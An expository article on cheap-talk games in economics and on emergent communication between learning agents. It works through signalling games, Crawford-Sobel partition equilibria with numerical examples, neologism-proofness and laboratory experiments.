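# Cheap talk equilibria and emergent communication among learning agents

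## Costless messages and the games they are added to

Cheap talk is communication that costs nothing, commits nobody to anything, and cannot be checked. The term comes from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's outcome depends on what the others do. Examples include a job applicant describing her own talents in an interview and a friend saying which restaurant he is heading for. Since the 1960s, economists and philosophers studying such messages have mainly tried to explain how words can carry information when nothing stops the speaker from lying. Since about 2016, computer scientists have trained pairs of learning programs that can send each other symbols, to see whether the programs come to use them. In both fields, the underlying question is how much honesty comes from the incentives of speaker and listener, and how much from their having a language.

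Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) describes the messages as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable". Costless means that no payoff depends directly on which message is sent. A lie takes no more effort than the truth, and Crawford's *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (1998) adds that nobody can punish it afterwards. Nonbinding means that the sender cannot commit in advance to telling the truth. Nonverifiable means that the listener cannot check the message. Such messages can still matter a great deal, because the listener may act on them, and that affects everybody's payoff. Farrell and Rabin think that economists who dismiss talk have missed this.

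Theories of communication that drop one of these properties reach quite different results. In costly signalling, the message is harder for some kinds of sender to send than for others, as a degree is easier for able workers to complete. In verifiable disclosure, the facts limit what the sender can say, so a firm without a clean audit cannot present one. Under commitment, the sender chooses a reporting rule before she learns anything, and others can hold her to it. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, distinguishes cheap talk from disclosure because the same messages are available in every state of the world, and from commitment because the sender cannot commit to a disclosure policy. The economist Navin Kartik calls the predictions of cheap talk and disclosure "polar" when interests conflict strongly. Cheap talk then conveys nothing, whereas disclosure tends to reveal everything,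 because a receiver assumes the worst about a sender who withholds evidence.

### One game, three senders

In the smallest game where a message could be useful, a fair coin puts the world into one of two *states*, A or B. The *sender* sees the state and sends one of two *messages*, x or y, which have no prior meaning. The *receiver* sees the message but not the state, and takes one of two *actions*, also called A and B. Each player then gets a *payoff*, a number for how well the game went for that player. The receiver earns 1 if the action matches the state and 0 otherwise.

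A strategy is a full plan for which message the sender sends in each state, or which action the receiver takes after each message. The sender may choose her message partly at random. An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. When one player has hidden information, theorists also require the receiver's beliefs to follow from the sender's strategy by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

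Whether the sender can tell the receiver anything depends on her payoffs, which we have not yet specified. Here are three possible senders.

| State | Action | Receiver earns | Sender who wants a match | Sender who wants a mismatch | Sender who always wants A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A | B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through a game in which a sender sees whether the state is A or B and a receiver tries to name it. Without messages, the receiver can only guess, and both players earn 0.5 on average. If the sender sends x in state A and y in state B, and the receiver answers x with A and y with B, both earn 1 every time. This is the highest possible payoff, so neither has a reason to change strategy.

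Wolitzky gives the general test for whether a sender can reveal everything in this way (assuming that the receiver has a single best action in each state). For every true state θ and every other state θ′,

u_S(a_R(θ), θ) ≥ u_S(a_R(θ′), θ),

where u_S is the sender's payoff and a_R(θ) is the receiver's best action in state θ. In words, the sender must like the response to the truth at least as well as the response to any lie. The sender who wants a mismatch fails this in both states. The sender who always wants A fails it in state B, and one failure is enough.

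Nor can these two senders reveal a little in equilibrium by telling the truth somewhat more often than not. Suppose the sender who wants a mismatch sends x even slightly more often in A than in B. Then x is evidence for A and y is evidence for B, so the receiver does best to take A after x and B after y. But the sender then earns 1 by always sending y in A and x in B, which contradicts the supposition. The same argument applies if she sends x more often in B. Now suppose x is evidence for A when it comes from the sender who always wants A. Then y is evidence for B, and because the two states started out equally likely, the receiver takes A after x and B after y. The sender will therefore send x in both states, so x is not evidence for A.

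Farrell and Rabin give a similar example of a firm, Rayco, that must assign an employee, Sally, to a demanding or an undemanding job without knowing her ability. If Sally prefers the job that suits her, she reports her ability truthfully and Rayco believes her. If she wants the demanding job regardless, she makes the same claim whatever her ability, and Rayco learns nothing. A footnote adds the perverse case, in which able people prefer to idle in the easy job and the less able want the demanding job's higher salary. Communication is no worse in that case than when Sally always wants the demanding job. Talk can therefore fail just because the sender's preferences don't depend on the truth, even if she doesn't want the receiver to be wrong.

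All three games also have an equilibrium in which nobody communicates, which economists call the *babbling equilibrium*. The sender picks her message by a coin toss unrelated to the state, and the receiver ignores it. He gains nothing by attending to a random message, and she gains nothing by changing a message he ignores. This holds whatever the players want, so every cheap talk game has a babbling equilibrium. With the second and third senders, no equilibrium is more informative. With the first, each player gets half a point less per round from babbling than from communicating, but neither can escape it alone. In the friendly version of the Rayco story, babbling would lead the firm to put everyone in the undemanding job, for an average payoff of 1.5 instead of 2, and Sally's average would drop from 1.5 to 0.5.

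### Common interests and opposed ones

The sender who wants a match comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who set out his signalling game in *Convention* (1969) to explain how signals could get their meaning by convention among people who have no language in which to agree on one. He described conventions as arbitrary patterns of behaviour that solve a group's coordination problems, and this is still arguably the received view in philosophy, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026). Kim Sterelny, writing about Brian Skyrms's book *Signals*, describes the game with flags. One agent sees the state of the world and cannot profitably act on it, but she can raise a red or a green flag where a second agent will see it.

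In its general form, the game has several states, one right act for each, and as many signals as states. Both players win when the receiver chooses the right act. Lewis called an equilibrium a *signalling system* if each state has its own signal and the receiver always chooses the right act. There are two such systems for two states (red for A, or red for B) and six for three states. All of them give the players the same payoffs, which is why Lewis could call the code a convention.

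Common interest makes successful communication possible but does not guarantee it. Besides babbling equilibria, games with three or more states have equilibria in which the signals distinguish some states but not others. Suppose the sender uses red for states 1 and 2, and either green or blue for state 3. The receiver chooses act 1 or act 2 with equal probability on red, and act 3 on green or blue. If the states are equally likely, they succeed two times in three. The sender would do worse if she alone switched to green for state 2, because the receiver would still respond with act 3.

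At the other extreme, each player wins only what the other loses. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) compares pure conflict, as in chess or pursuit, with pure collaboration, as in charades or a rendezvous. Schelling writes, "In one the premium is on secrecy, in the other on revelation." A player in pure conflict can protect himself by randomising his moves so that his opponent cannot predict them. Schelling also cites an experiment by O. K. Moore and M. I. Berkowitz that combined the two extremes. Two teams of three played against each other over a single telephone line shared by all six people, and nobody could arrange a code beforehand. Every player needed to use words that his two teammates would understand but his three opponents would not.

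Schelling was sceptical of talk in mixed cases, where both players gain from understanding each other but each could also gain by deceiving the other. "Talk can be cheap when moves are not," he wrote, meaning that moves count as evidence in a way that speech does not, because they bring visible costs and risks. The 2005 Nobel committee's survey of his work credits him with drawing attention to these mixed cases and away from games of pure conflict like chess. According to Wolitzky, thinking about mixed cases also prompted Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, to model a sender whose interests are close to the receiver's but not identical.

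### What strict opposition rules out

A game is zero-sum when one player's gain is always the other's loss, so their payoffs add up to zero or some other fixed number. The sender who wants a mismatch is playing such a game, since her payoff and the receiver's always add up to one. In every equilibrium of a zero-sum game with costless messages, both players get the same payoffs as they would from babbling.

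1. The receiver can ignore all messages and take the action that is best on the initial odds. In equilibrium he therefore earns at least his babbling payoff.
2. The sender can send one and the same message in every state. That message then tells him nothing, so whatever he does on hearing it earns him at most his babbling payoff.
3. The payoffs add up to a fixed number. What the sender can secure for herself in step 2 is therefore a ceiling on what the receiver can earn, and the ceiling is at the same height as the floor in step 1.

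Crawford argues that in a zero-sum game, any response to the message that helped the receiver would by definition hurt the sender. This result concerns payoffs, so messages may still carry information that the receiver cannot profit from.

It also fails when the players merely rank the outcomes in opposite orders, as Wolitzky notes, and *Communication and Common Interest* (Godfrey-Smith and Martínez, 2013) gives games in which it fails. One of them, shown below, has three equally likely states and three acts. Each cell gives the sender's payoff and then the receiver's.

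| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 1, 8 | 8, 1 | 0, 6 |
| Act 2 | 3, 7 | 6, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Act 3 | 8, 1 | 1, 8 | 5, 3 |

In every column, the sender and receiver rank the acts in opposite orders. Yet the game has an equilibrium in which both do slightly better than they would by babbling. The sender sends x in state 1 and y in state 3, and in state 2 she sends x with probability 4/7 and y with probability 3/7. The receiver answers x with act 2, and y with act 1 (probability 5/7) or act 3 (probability 2/7). On average the sender earns about 3.48 and the receiver about 5.05, whereas babbling would give the sender at most 3.33 and the receiver 5.

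The receiver has no reason to deviate because x is ambiguous. Act 1 would give him 8 in state 1 but only 1 in state 2, and x may come from either state. Act 2 is safer, and in state 1 it is the second-best act for both players. The sender does equally well with either message in states 1 and 2, and better with y in state 3. The possible joint gain appears in the players' total payoffs, not in their rankings of the acts. In state 1, act 2 gives them a total of 10 points and each of the other acts gives 9. In state 3, act 3 gives them 8 and each of the others gives 6.

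Such games are rare. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez generated 1,500 random games for each degree of agreement between the two rankings, with payoffs from 0 to 99, and searched each game for an equilibrium in which the receiver's acts varied with the state. Only a small number of games had one when the rankings were fully reversed, and the proportion rose steadily with agreement. Their search method can miss equilibria, so the true proportions may be higher. The example above is also fragile, because the sender could send y in every state without lowering her payoff, which would end the communication. Still, two parties with fully reversed rankings may communicate, and only the strict zero-sum case rules this out.

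### Players that learn

The players so far have chosen their strategies by reasoning, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent learns one by trial and error. The agent is a program that takes actions, receives a number called the *reward* after them, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Its *policy*, the counterpart of a strategy, is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation.

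In Q-learning, one of the basic methods, the agent keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each action. The entry Q(s, a) is its current estimate of what action a is worth in situation s. In the two-state game the sender's table has a row for each state and a column for each message, and the receiver's has a row for each message and a column for each action. After every round the agent moves the entry it has just used part of the way towards the reward r that it got:

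Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r − Q(s, a)].

The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1. If it is 0.1, a reward of 1 raises an entry of 0.5 to 0.55. In games with several steps, the agent also counts the estimated value of the situation it reaches. It usually takes the action with the highest entry, but it must sometimes *explore* by trying another action at random, since it cannot learn the value of actions it never takes. Larger systems use a neural network instead of the table.

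An even simpler scheme needs only urns. In an example from The Philosophers' Magazine, the sexton of the Old North Church can see whether the British are coming by land or by sea, but his signals have no meaning yet. He keeps an urn for each kind of invasion and draws a ball from the matching urn to decide which signal to give. If the colonists respond correctly, he adds another ball of the same kind to that urn, which makes the signal more likely next time.

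Two agents trained together play the same game repeatedly, each updating from its own reward. This is harder than learning alone because, as Garrido-Merchán explains, an agent can treat the other player as part of a fixed environment only while that player's behavior stays the same, and here both are changing. At the start neither table has any pattern in it, and x carries no information. Suppose the sender happens to send x a little more often in state A. The receiver's estimate for action A after x rises, so it takes A after x more often. That raises the sender's estimate for x in state A, and the accidental pattern grows into a code. If no such pattern takes hold, the channel stays unused. Garrido-Merchán insists that such a training run has converged to the babbling equilibrium. When the sender wants a mismatch, its rewards fall as soon as the receiver picks up a pattern, so it learns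 to drop the pattern.

The programmer chooses each agent's reward. A *self-interested* agent receives its own payoff, and a *prosocial* agent receives the sum of its own payoff and its partner's. These terms describe only the reward formula, so a self-interested agent can still be honest, as the sender who wants a match is. When both agents are prosocial, they maximise the same sum, so any game becomes one of common interest and meets Wolitzky's test for full revelation. They may not need to communicate, however. If the sender wants a match, the sum is double the original payoff. If the sender wants a mismatch, the sum is always 1, so there is nothing to learn. If the sender always wants A, the sum in state A is 2 after action A and 0 after action B, while in state B it is 1 after either action. A receiver that always takes A therefore gets the maximum without reading any messages.

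To see whether agents are using a channel, researchers need a measure that does not require them to know the code. *Mutual information* is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a state S and a message M it is

I(S; M) = Σ p(s, m) log₂ [ p(s, m) / (p(s) p(m)) ],

with the sum taken over all pairs of state and message. The unit is the bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In the two-state game a sender with a perfect code transmits 1 bit and a babbling one 0, and a sender who gets it right nine times in ten transmits about 0.53. With three equally likely states the most possible is 1.58 bits. Lewis's players with their half-way code manage 0.92, and the pair with reversed rankings 0.67.

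The mutual information between states and messages can be high even if the receiver ignores every message. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez therefore measure the mutual information between states and the receiver's acts, which cannot exceed the first quantity because the receiver learns about the state only through the messages. Neither quantity measures honesty. With two equally likely states, a sender that always reports the wrong one transmits a full bit, and a receiver that has learned to reverse the reports acts on them without error. If the symbols had no prior meaning, there is no basis for calling either this code or its reverse dishonest.

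## What a biased adviser can credibly say

Most advice falls between Lewis's game of pure common interest and the zero-sum game. Adviser and decision-maker agree that a worse situation calls for a stronger response, but they disagree about how strong it should be. A 2025 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture gives the example of a central bank where everyone agrees to cut interest rates when the economy weakens, but one adviser always wants them a little lower than her colleagues do. Crawford and Sobel's model of such cases is still the standard one, usually in the following simple form.

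The state θ is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the receiver's action a is also a number. Each player suffers a loss, which is the negative of a payoff, so smaller is better:

receiver's loss = (a − θ)²

sender's loss = (a − θ − b)²

The receiver wants the action to equal the state, and the sender wants it higher by a *bias* b > 0. Both players know b, so the sender's only private information is the state. Because losses are quadratic, the receiver does best to choose the average of the states he still thinks possible. If he knows only that the state lies in an interval, he picks the midpoint.

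### Why precise reports unravel

Suppose the sender reports the exact state and the receiver believes her. Let b be 0.12 and the state 0.30. If she reports 0.30, he takes action 0.30, but she wants 0.42, so she reports 0.42 instead. The receiver can work this out and subtract 0.12 from her report. But then she adds 0.24, and once he subtracts 0.24, she adds 0.36. Whatever discount he applies, she wants to add that discount plus b, so they never settle on a discount.

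Using a secret code instead of numbers would not make full revelation possible. If each state has its own message and the receiver understands them all, the sender in state θ can send the message for θ + b, or the message for 1 if θ + b is more than 1. She does better by lying in every state except the highest, so this game fails the test for full revelation almost everywhere.

Even a tiny bias rules out full revelation when the state is continuous, because the sender can always claim a slightly higher state. Wolitzky gives an example in which the state can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. With a bias of 3/16, a sender in state 0 loses (3/16)² by telling the truth and only (1/16)² by claiming 1/4, so full revelation still fails. With a bias below 1/8, the true state is closer to her preferred action than the next state up, so she reports honestly. As the grid of states gets finer, the largest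 bias that allows full revelation shrinks towards zero.

### Where the boundaries must lie

Vague messages can remain credible when precise ones cannot. Suppose that the sender says only "low" or "high", and that the receiver at first takes these words to mean below and above one half. He answers "low" with 0.25 and "high" with 0.75. With a bias of 0.12, the sender says "high" whenever θ + 0.12 is nearer to 0.75 than to 0.25, which happens when θ is above 0.38. The receiver learns this and lowers his answers to 0.19 and 0.69, so she then says "high" whenever θ is above 0.32. The boundary has moved by 0.12 and then by 0.06. Each later move is half the previous one, so the boundary approaches 0.26. The exaggeration stops growing because a shift in the boundary moves the receiver's answers by only half as much.

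In equilibrium, a sender whose state lies exactly on the boundary must be indifferent between the two messages. If she strictly preferred "high", senders in slightly lower states would prefer it too and would switch. Since she is indifferent and the sender's preferred action rises with the state, senders above the boundary prefer the higher action and those below it prefer the lower one.

The same reasoning works for any number of intervals. Let the boundaries be 0 = t₀ < t₁ < … < t_N = 1, and let the message reveal only which interval holds the state. The receiver's action for interval j is its midpoint, a_j = (t_{j−1} + t_j)/2. The sender on boundary t_j wants the action t_j + b, and she is indifferent when this lies halfway between the two neighbouring actions:

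t_j + b = (a_j + a_{j+1})/2 = (t_{j−1} + 2t_j + t_{j+1})/4.

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

t_{j+1} − t_j = (t_j − t_{j−1}) + 4b.

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. The MIT lecturer gives an intuition for the 4. If two neighbouring intervals had equal lengths, the average of their midpoints would be the boundary between them, but the sender needs that average to be b higher. With the lower interval fixed, the upper midpoint must rise by 2b to raise the average by b. The upper end must then rise by 4b, because the midpoint moves half as far as the end.

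The lengths have to add up to 1. If the first is ℓ₁, then

1 = Nℓ₁ + 4b(1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)) = Nℓ₁ + 2bN(N − 1),

so that

ℓ₁ = (1 − 2bN(N − 1))/N.

An equilibrium with N intervals exists only if this length is positive, which means that b must be smaller than 1/(2N(N − 1)).

| Bias | Largest possible number of intervals |
|---|---|
| 1/4 or more | 1 (babbling) |
| from 1/12 to just under 1/4 | 2 |
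| from 1/24 to just under 1/12 | 3 |
| from 1/40 to just under 1/24 | 4 |

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models on this game, gives the largest N as −1/2 + ½√(1 + 2/b), rounded up to a whole number. For small biases this is roughly 1/√(2b), so the bias must be about four times smaller to double the number of intervals.

When the bias b is more than 1/4, the only equilibrium is babbling. A receiver who learns nothing takes action 0.5. Even in state 0, the lowest possible state, the sender wants action b, which is nearer to 0.5 than to 0, so she would rather be taken for an average sender than have the receiver know the truth. She would therefore abandon any message that singled out the low states.

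The sender cannot do better than intervals by using a cleverer scheme. Wolitzky's proof takes any two actions that the receiver sometimes chooses in equilibrium, a and a higher one a′. The sender prefers a in some states and a′ in others, so there is a state θ* at which she is indifferent, and θ* + b lies halfway between the two actions. Below θ* she strictly prefers a, and above it she strictly prefers a′. The receiver therefore takes a only when the state is at most θ*, so a, his best action given those states, is at most θ*. By the same reasoning, a′ is at least θ*. Since a is at most θ* and the midpoint is b above θ*, a′ must be at least 2b higher than a. Only finitely many such actions fit between 0 and 1, and the states that lead to each one form an interval.

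### A bias of 0.12, worked through

With a bias of b = 0.12, a two-interval equilibrium has a first interval of length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26 and a second of length 0.26 + 0.48 = 0.74. The sender says "low" if the state is between 0 and 0.26 and "high" if it is between 0.26 and 1. The receiver responds with the midpoint of the reported interval, 0.13 or 0.63. A sender at 0.26 wants 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both responses.

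Away from the boundary, the adviser clearly prefers one message. At 0.20 she wants 0.32, which is nearer to 0.13 than to 0.63, so she says "low". At 0.30 she wants 0.42, which is nearer to 0.63, so she says "high". Three intervals are impossible, because even if the first had zero length, the other two would need lengths of 0.48 and 0.96, which total more than 1.

When this sender says "high", she is truthfully but vaguely telling the receiver which side of the boundary the state is on, and he interprets her correctly. The choice of words is as arbitrary here as in Lewis's game. The sender in state 0.30 could just as well announce a number picked at random between 0.26 and 1, such as 0.81. That would be false if taken literally, but a receiver who understood that any number above 0.26 meant "high" would still answer with 0.63 and would not be misled.

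Suppose the adviser sends a message not used in the equilibrium, such as "the state is exactly 0.31". The lecturer has the receiver treat any unexpected message as though it were one of the expected ones, so she gains nothing by sending it. He points out that this argument doesn't work in costly signalling, because an unexpected message may cost less to send there. The model doesn't address whether a real listener would ignore such a plain statement, which is a question about language.

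If the bias falls to 0.04, four intervals become possible. The first has length (1 − 0.96)/4 = 0.01, and each later interval is 0.16 longer than the one before it. The boundaries are 0.01, 0.18 and 0.51, and the receiver's actions are 0.005, 0.095, 0.345 and 0.755. The sender can be quite exact about low states but has to be vague about high ones, because her bias makes high claims suspect. The mutual information between the state and the message is about 1.53 bits, compared with 0.83 bits when the bias is 0.12.

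### What mistrust costs the sender

Within an interval of length ℓ, the average squared distance from the midpoint is ℓ²/12. The state falls in that interval with probability ℓ, so the receiver's average loss is the sum of ℓ³/12 over all the intervals. For a bias of 0.12 this comes to (0.26³ + 0.74³)/12, or about 0.035. Hasani Balyani and colleagues give figures for this outcome and for two others that are useful for comparison.

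| Outcome with b = 0.12 | Receiver's average loss | Sender's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Babbling (the action is always 0.5) | 0.0833 | 0.0977 |
| Two intervals | 0.0352 | 0.0496 |
| Sender reports the truth and the receiver believes her | 0 | 0.0144 |

When the sender says only "low" or "high", the receiver loses less than half as much as under babbling, and the sender's loss falls by the same amount. Her loss is still more than three times what it would be if she could report the exact state and be believed, even though the action would then always be 0.12 too low for her.

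This happens because the sender cannot raise the receiver's average action. He knows her strategy and corrects for it, so his average action equals the average state, 0.5, in every equilibrium (here, 0.26 × 0.13 + 0.74 × 0.63). Her average loss is therefore always the receiver's loss plus b². The receiver's loss, 0.0352, comes from the vagueness of her messages. The b² term, 0.0144, comes from their disagreement, and no message can reduce it. Vagueness accounts for about 70% of her total loss and gains her nothing on average.

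The sender is worse off because the receiver doesn't trust her, even though he is never fooled on average. The harm comes entirely from what she would do if he took her at her word. If she could commit to a reporting rule before learning the state, she would choose to tell the whole truth. Without commitment, she cannot credibly do so, because once she has seen the state she has a reason to exaggerate.

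A sender with a smaller bias loses less in total, but mistrust makes up a larger share of the loss.

| Bias | Most intervals | Boundaries | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss | Sender's loss if truthful and believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.0033 | 0.0034 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.0132 | 0.0148 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 0.0263 | 0.0327 | 0.0064 |
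| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.0352 | 0.0496 | 0.0144 |

At a bias of 0.01, the sender loses 34 times as much as she would if the receiver believed her. Adding up the cubes of the interval lengths shows why. With N intervals, the receiver's loss is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is what he would lose with N equal intervals, and the second is the extra loss because the intervals are unequal. If b is small and N is as large as possible, the two terms are about equal and add up to roughly b/3. The sender loses only b² from the disagreement itself. Cutting the bias to a tenth therefore divides the loss from disagreement by a hundred, but the loss from mistrust by only about ten. Two people who want almost the same thing still lose a noticeable amount of information, and that lost information causes nearly all of the harm.

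These are averages over all states, and the sender's payoff varies a good deal from state to state. With a bias of 0.12, she gets exactly the action she wants in states 0.01 and 0.51. Between 0 and 0.13, and again between 0.39 and 0.63, she does better in the two-interval equilibrium than she would by telling the truth and being believed. She does worst in state 1, where she wants 1.12 and gets 0.63, because she cannot credibly tell the receiver that this "high" is an extreme one. An adviser known to favor strong measures therefore has the most trouble being understood when such measures are necessary.

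### The general theorem

Little of this depends on equally likely states or squared losses. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, restate Crawford and Sobel's theorem with its assumptions:

- The state lies between 0 and 1, and its probabilities follow a smooth distribution with a density. The players know everything about the game in advance, except that only the sender learns the state.
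- In each state, each player has a single best action, and payoffs fall off smoothly on either side of it at an increasing rate.
- For both players, a higher state makes higher actions more attractive. Each player's best action therefore rises with the state.
- The sender's best action is higher than the receiver's in every state.

In every equilibrium under these assumptions, the sender reveals which interval the state is in, the receiver takes his best action for that interval, and the sender is indifferent between the two neighbouring actions at each boundary. These are the *partition equilibria*. The number of intervals has a maximum, N*, and for every whole number N from 1 to N* there is at least one equilibrium in which the receiver takes exactly N different actions. The third assumption ensures that the states leading to the same action form an interval, and the fourth keeps the number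 of intervals finite.

*Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) gives a counterexample to some statements in the original proof, then a correct proof, so the theorem still holds. Wolitzky traces the error to the last part, the claim that whenever an equilibrium with N intervals exists, so does one with N − 1.

Crawford and Sobel needed a further condition to compare the equilibria with each other. Start from 0 and build up a list of boundaries, each satisfying the indifference rule. The condition is that a longer first interval must push every later boundary to the right. The simple model meets it, because each interval's length is just the first length plus a multiple of 4b. There is then exactly one equilibrium for each number of intervals, and before the state is known, both players expect to do better in those with more intervals. For a bias of 0.04, the formula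 above gives these losses:

| Intervals | Boundaries | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.0833 | 0.0849 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.0224 | 0.0240 |
| 3 | 0.173, 0.507 | 0.0135 | 0.0151 |
| 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.0132 | 0.0148 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first boundary, and the fourth interval adds almost nothing. Chen and colleagues warn that it is misleading to call the equilibrium with N* intervals the most informative one, as economists usually do, because adding intervals typically moves the existing boundaries. In the two-interval equilibrium above, the receiver can tell a state of 0.40 from one of 0.45. In the four-interval equilibrium he knows more on average, but he can't tell those two states apart, because both lie between 0.18 and 0.51.

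The players also stop agreeing on how to rank the equilibria once the sender has seen the state. Chen and colleagues note that whenever there are several equilibria, the babbling one gives the sender in some state her ideal action. With a bias of 0.12, this is the sender in state 0.38, whose ideal action is 0.5. Senders in states from about 0.195 to 0.445 would rather have the receiver hear nothing than hear "low" or "high". Once she knows the state, a sender has no reason to care which equilibrium was best on average, so we can't predict from the shared ranking alone which one people will play.

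Under the same condition, Crawford and Sobel show that the receiver expects to do better when the two players' preferences are more alike, provided they play the equilibrium with the most intervals. In the simple model, the existing intervals become more equal in length as the bias falls, which makes the messages more useful. When the bias drops below one of the thresholds, a new interval appears at the bottom of the scale. It is very short at first, like the one from 0 to 0.01 at a bias of 0.04, so the losses change gradually even though the number of messages jumps.

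### Beyond one dimension

In the model, the state is a single number and the two players disagree about that number, but many questions have more than one part. Suppose an adviser knows how much a country should spend on its army and on its navy, and the right figure for one gives no clue about the other. She wants more for the army than the decision-maker does, but she agrees with him about the navy. She can report the navy figure exactly, however large her bias about the army, because nothing she says about the navy affects what he spends on the army. The limit of 1/4 applies only to the subject on which they disagree.

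A sender may be able to communicate even when she seems to have the same bias about everything. Wolitzky presents an example by the economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and a buyer will buy at most one. Only the seller knows what each good is worth to the buyer, and only the buyer knows what buying nothing is worth to him. Each of these values is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The seller just wants a sale. With only one good, she would praise it whatever it was worth, and the buyer would learn nothing. With two, she can say which is better. Without her advice, the buyer expects either good to be worth 1/2 and buys half the time. If she names the better one, he expects it to be worth 2/3 and buys two-thirds of the time. The chance of a sale is the same whichever good she names, so she has no reason to name the wrong one.

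Chakraborty and Harbaugh proved that an equilibrium in which the sender conveys some information always exists if the state has at least two dimensions, the receiver's best action is his average estimate of the state, and the sender's payoff depends continuously on the action but not on the state. In two dimensions, the proof uses a line that cuts the set of possible states in two, and the sender says which side the state is on. She may prefer the receiver's response to one side over his response to the other. If the line is turned gradually through half a circle, the two sides change places, so her preference reverses. At some angle in between she must be indifferent, and there she can tell the truth.

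The conclusion that both players prefer more information does not fully carry over to such games. The sender has to get the same payoff from every message she uses, or she would always send the best one. The babbling action is an average of the actions that follow those messages. If she likes an average of two actions at least as much as the worse of the two, she does at least as well by babbling. Wolitzky doubts that informative equilibria are reasonable when the sender could do better by staying silent.

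He also questions these results because they depend on the sender telling the truth when she does not care which message she sends. If she had even a slight private preference for one of the buyer's responses, that preference, rather than the state, would seem to determine her message. The partition equilibria are less vulnerable to this problem. In Crawford and Sobel's game, the sender is indifferent only when the state falls exactly on a boundary between intervals. Otherwise, she strictly prefers the message for the interval that contains the state.

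## What a shared language adds

Nothing in the theory so far depends on what words mean. In the friendly version of the Rayco story, Sally could say "swordfish" if her ability is high and "sauerkraut" if it is low, and Farrell and Rabin note that this is an equilibrium as long as Rayco understands her. She could even say "my ability is low" when it is high, and vice versa. If we shuffle the messages in any cheap talk equilibrium, and the receiver's responses to match, we get another equilibrium with the same payoffs. Babbling is also still an equilibrium. So the theory doesn't predict that Sally will use plain English or that Rayco will listen, although most people would expect both.

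In costly signalling games, economists discard implausible equilibria by restricting what the receiver may believe after a message that no sender would send in equilibrium. Lai and Lim (2018), in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games*, explain why this does not work for cheap talk. For any equilibrium with unused messages, there is another with the same payoffs in which the sender uses them as synonyms for an expected message, so no message is unexpected. To rule out any equilibrium, we have to assume that words had meaning before the game began. Farrell and Rabin call this the rich-language assumption, under which the receiver may disbelieve a message but will always understand it.

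### Statements that nobody expected

Farrell had worked out the consequences in 1993, in *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games*. He supposes that for every set K of states there is a sentence meaning "the state is in K", which both players understand and which the sender does not use in the equilibrium under examination. He calls such a sentence a *neologism*. On hearing one, the receiver asks who would want to say it. The neologism is credible if

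- every sender whose state is in K would do strictly better than in the equilibrium if the receiver believed her and responded accordingly, and
- no sender whose state is outside K would do better.

An equilibrium is *neologism-proof* if no credible neologism exists.

Suppose Rayco and Sally are in a babbling equilibrium, where Rayco gives everyone the undemanding job. An able Sally then earns 0 and a less able one earns 1. If she says "My ability is high" and Rayco believes her, she gets the demanding job, which is worth 2 to an able Sally and 0 to a less able one. Only an able Sally gains from being believed, so the statement is credible and babbling is not neologism-proof. A shared language thus lets Sally end the babbling on her own.

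A shared language can also help the sender withhold information. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two jobs needs doing. She earns 2 if Rayco hires her for the right job, 1 for the wrong one, and 3 as a manager who chooses the job herself. Rayco earns 5, −2 and 3 respectively. In one equilibrium, she reveals the right job and earns 2. But suppose she says, "I won't tell you." If Rayco takes this at face value, it expects 1.5 from hiring her for either job and 3 from making her a manager, so it makes her a manager. Sally then earns 3 instead of 2 whichever job is right, so her refusal is credible. The revealing equilibrium survives only if Rayco interprets anything Sally says, including a refusal to answer, as naming one of the two jobs.

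Lai and Lim tested a game of this kind with students in Hong Kong. Senders earned 20 if the receiver worked out their state and 30 if he was left guessing. When the only messages were two sentences naming the two states, senders told the truth 85% of the time, and 66% of rounds ended in full revelation, meaning that the receiver learned the state from a true message and acted on it. Other students played with the same payoffs and one extra sentence, "I won't tell you." Senders in both states used it 45% of the time, and full revelation fell to 21%. Since the payoffs were unchanged, the change in behaviour came from having a way to refuse to answer. In a second game, only senders in one of the two states would gain from silence, so the refusal is not credible by Farrell's definition. Full revelation in that game was 55% without the extra sentence and 39% with it, a difference that could be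 due to chance.

Farrell's test does not determine which words the players use. Sally's "swordfish" equilibrium passes because she already gets the job that suits her and would gain nothing from a new statement. *Meaning in Communication Games* (2022) proposes a different kind of equilibrium, which does predict how players use an existing language that they share to varying degrees.

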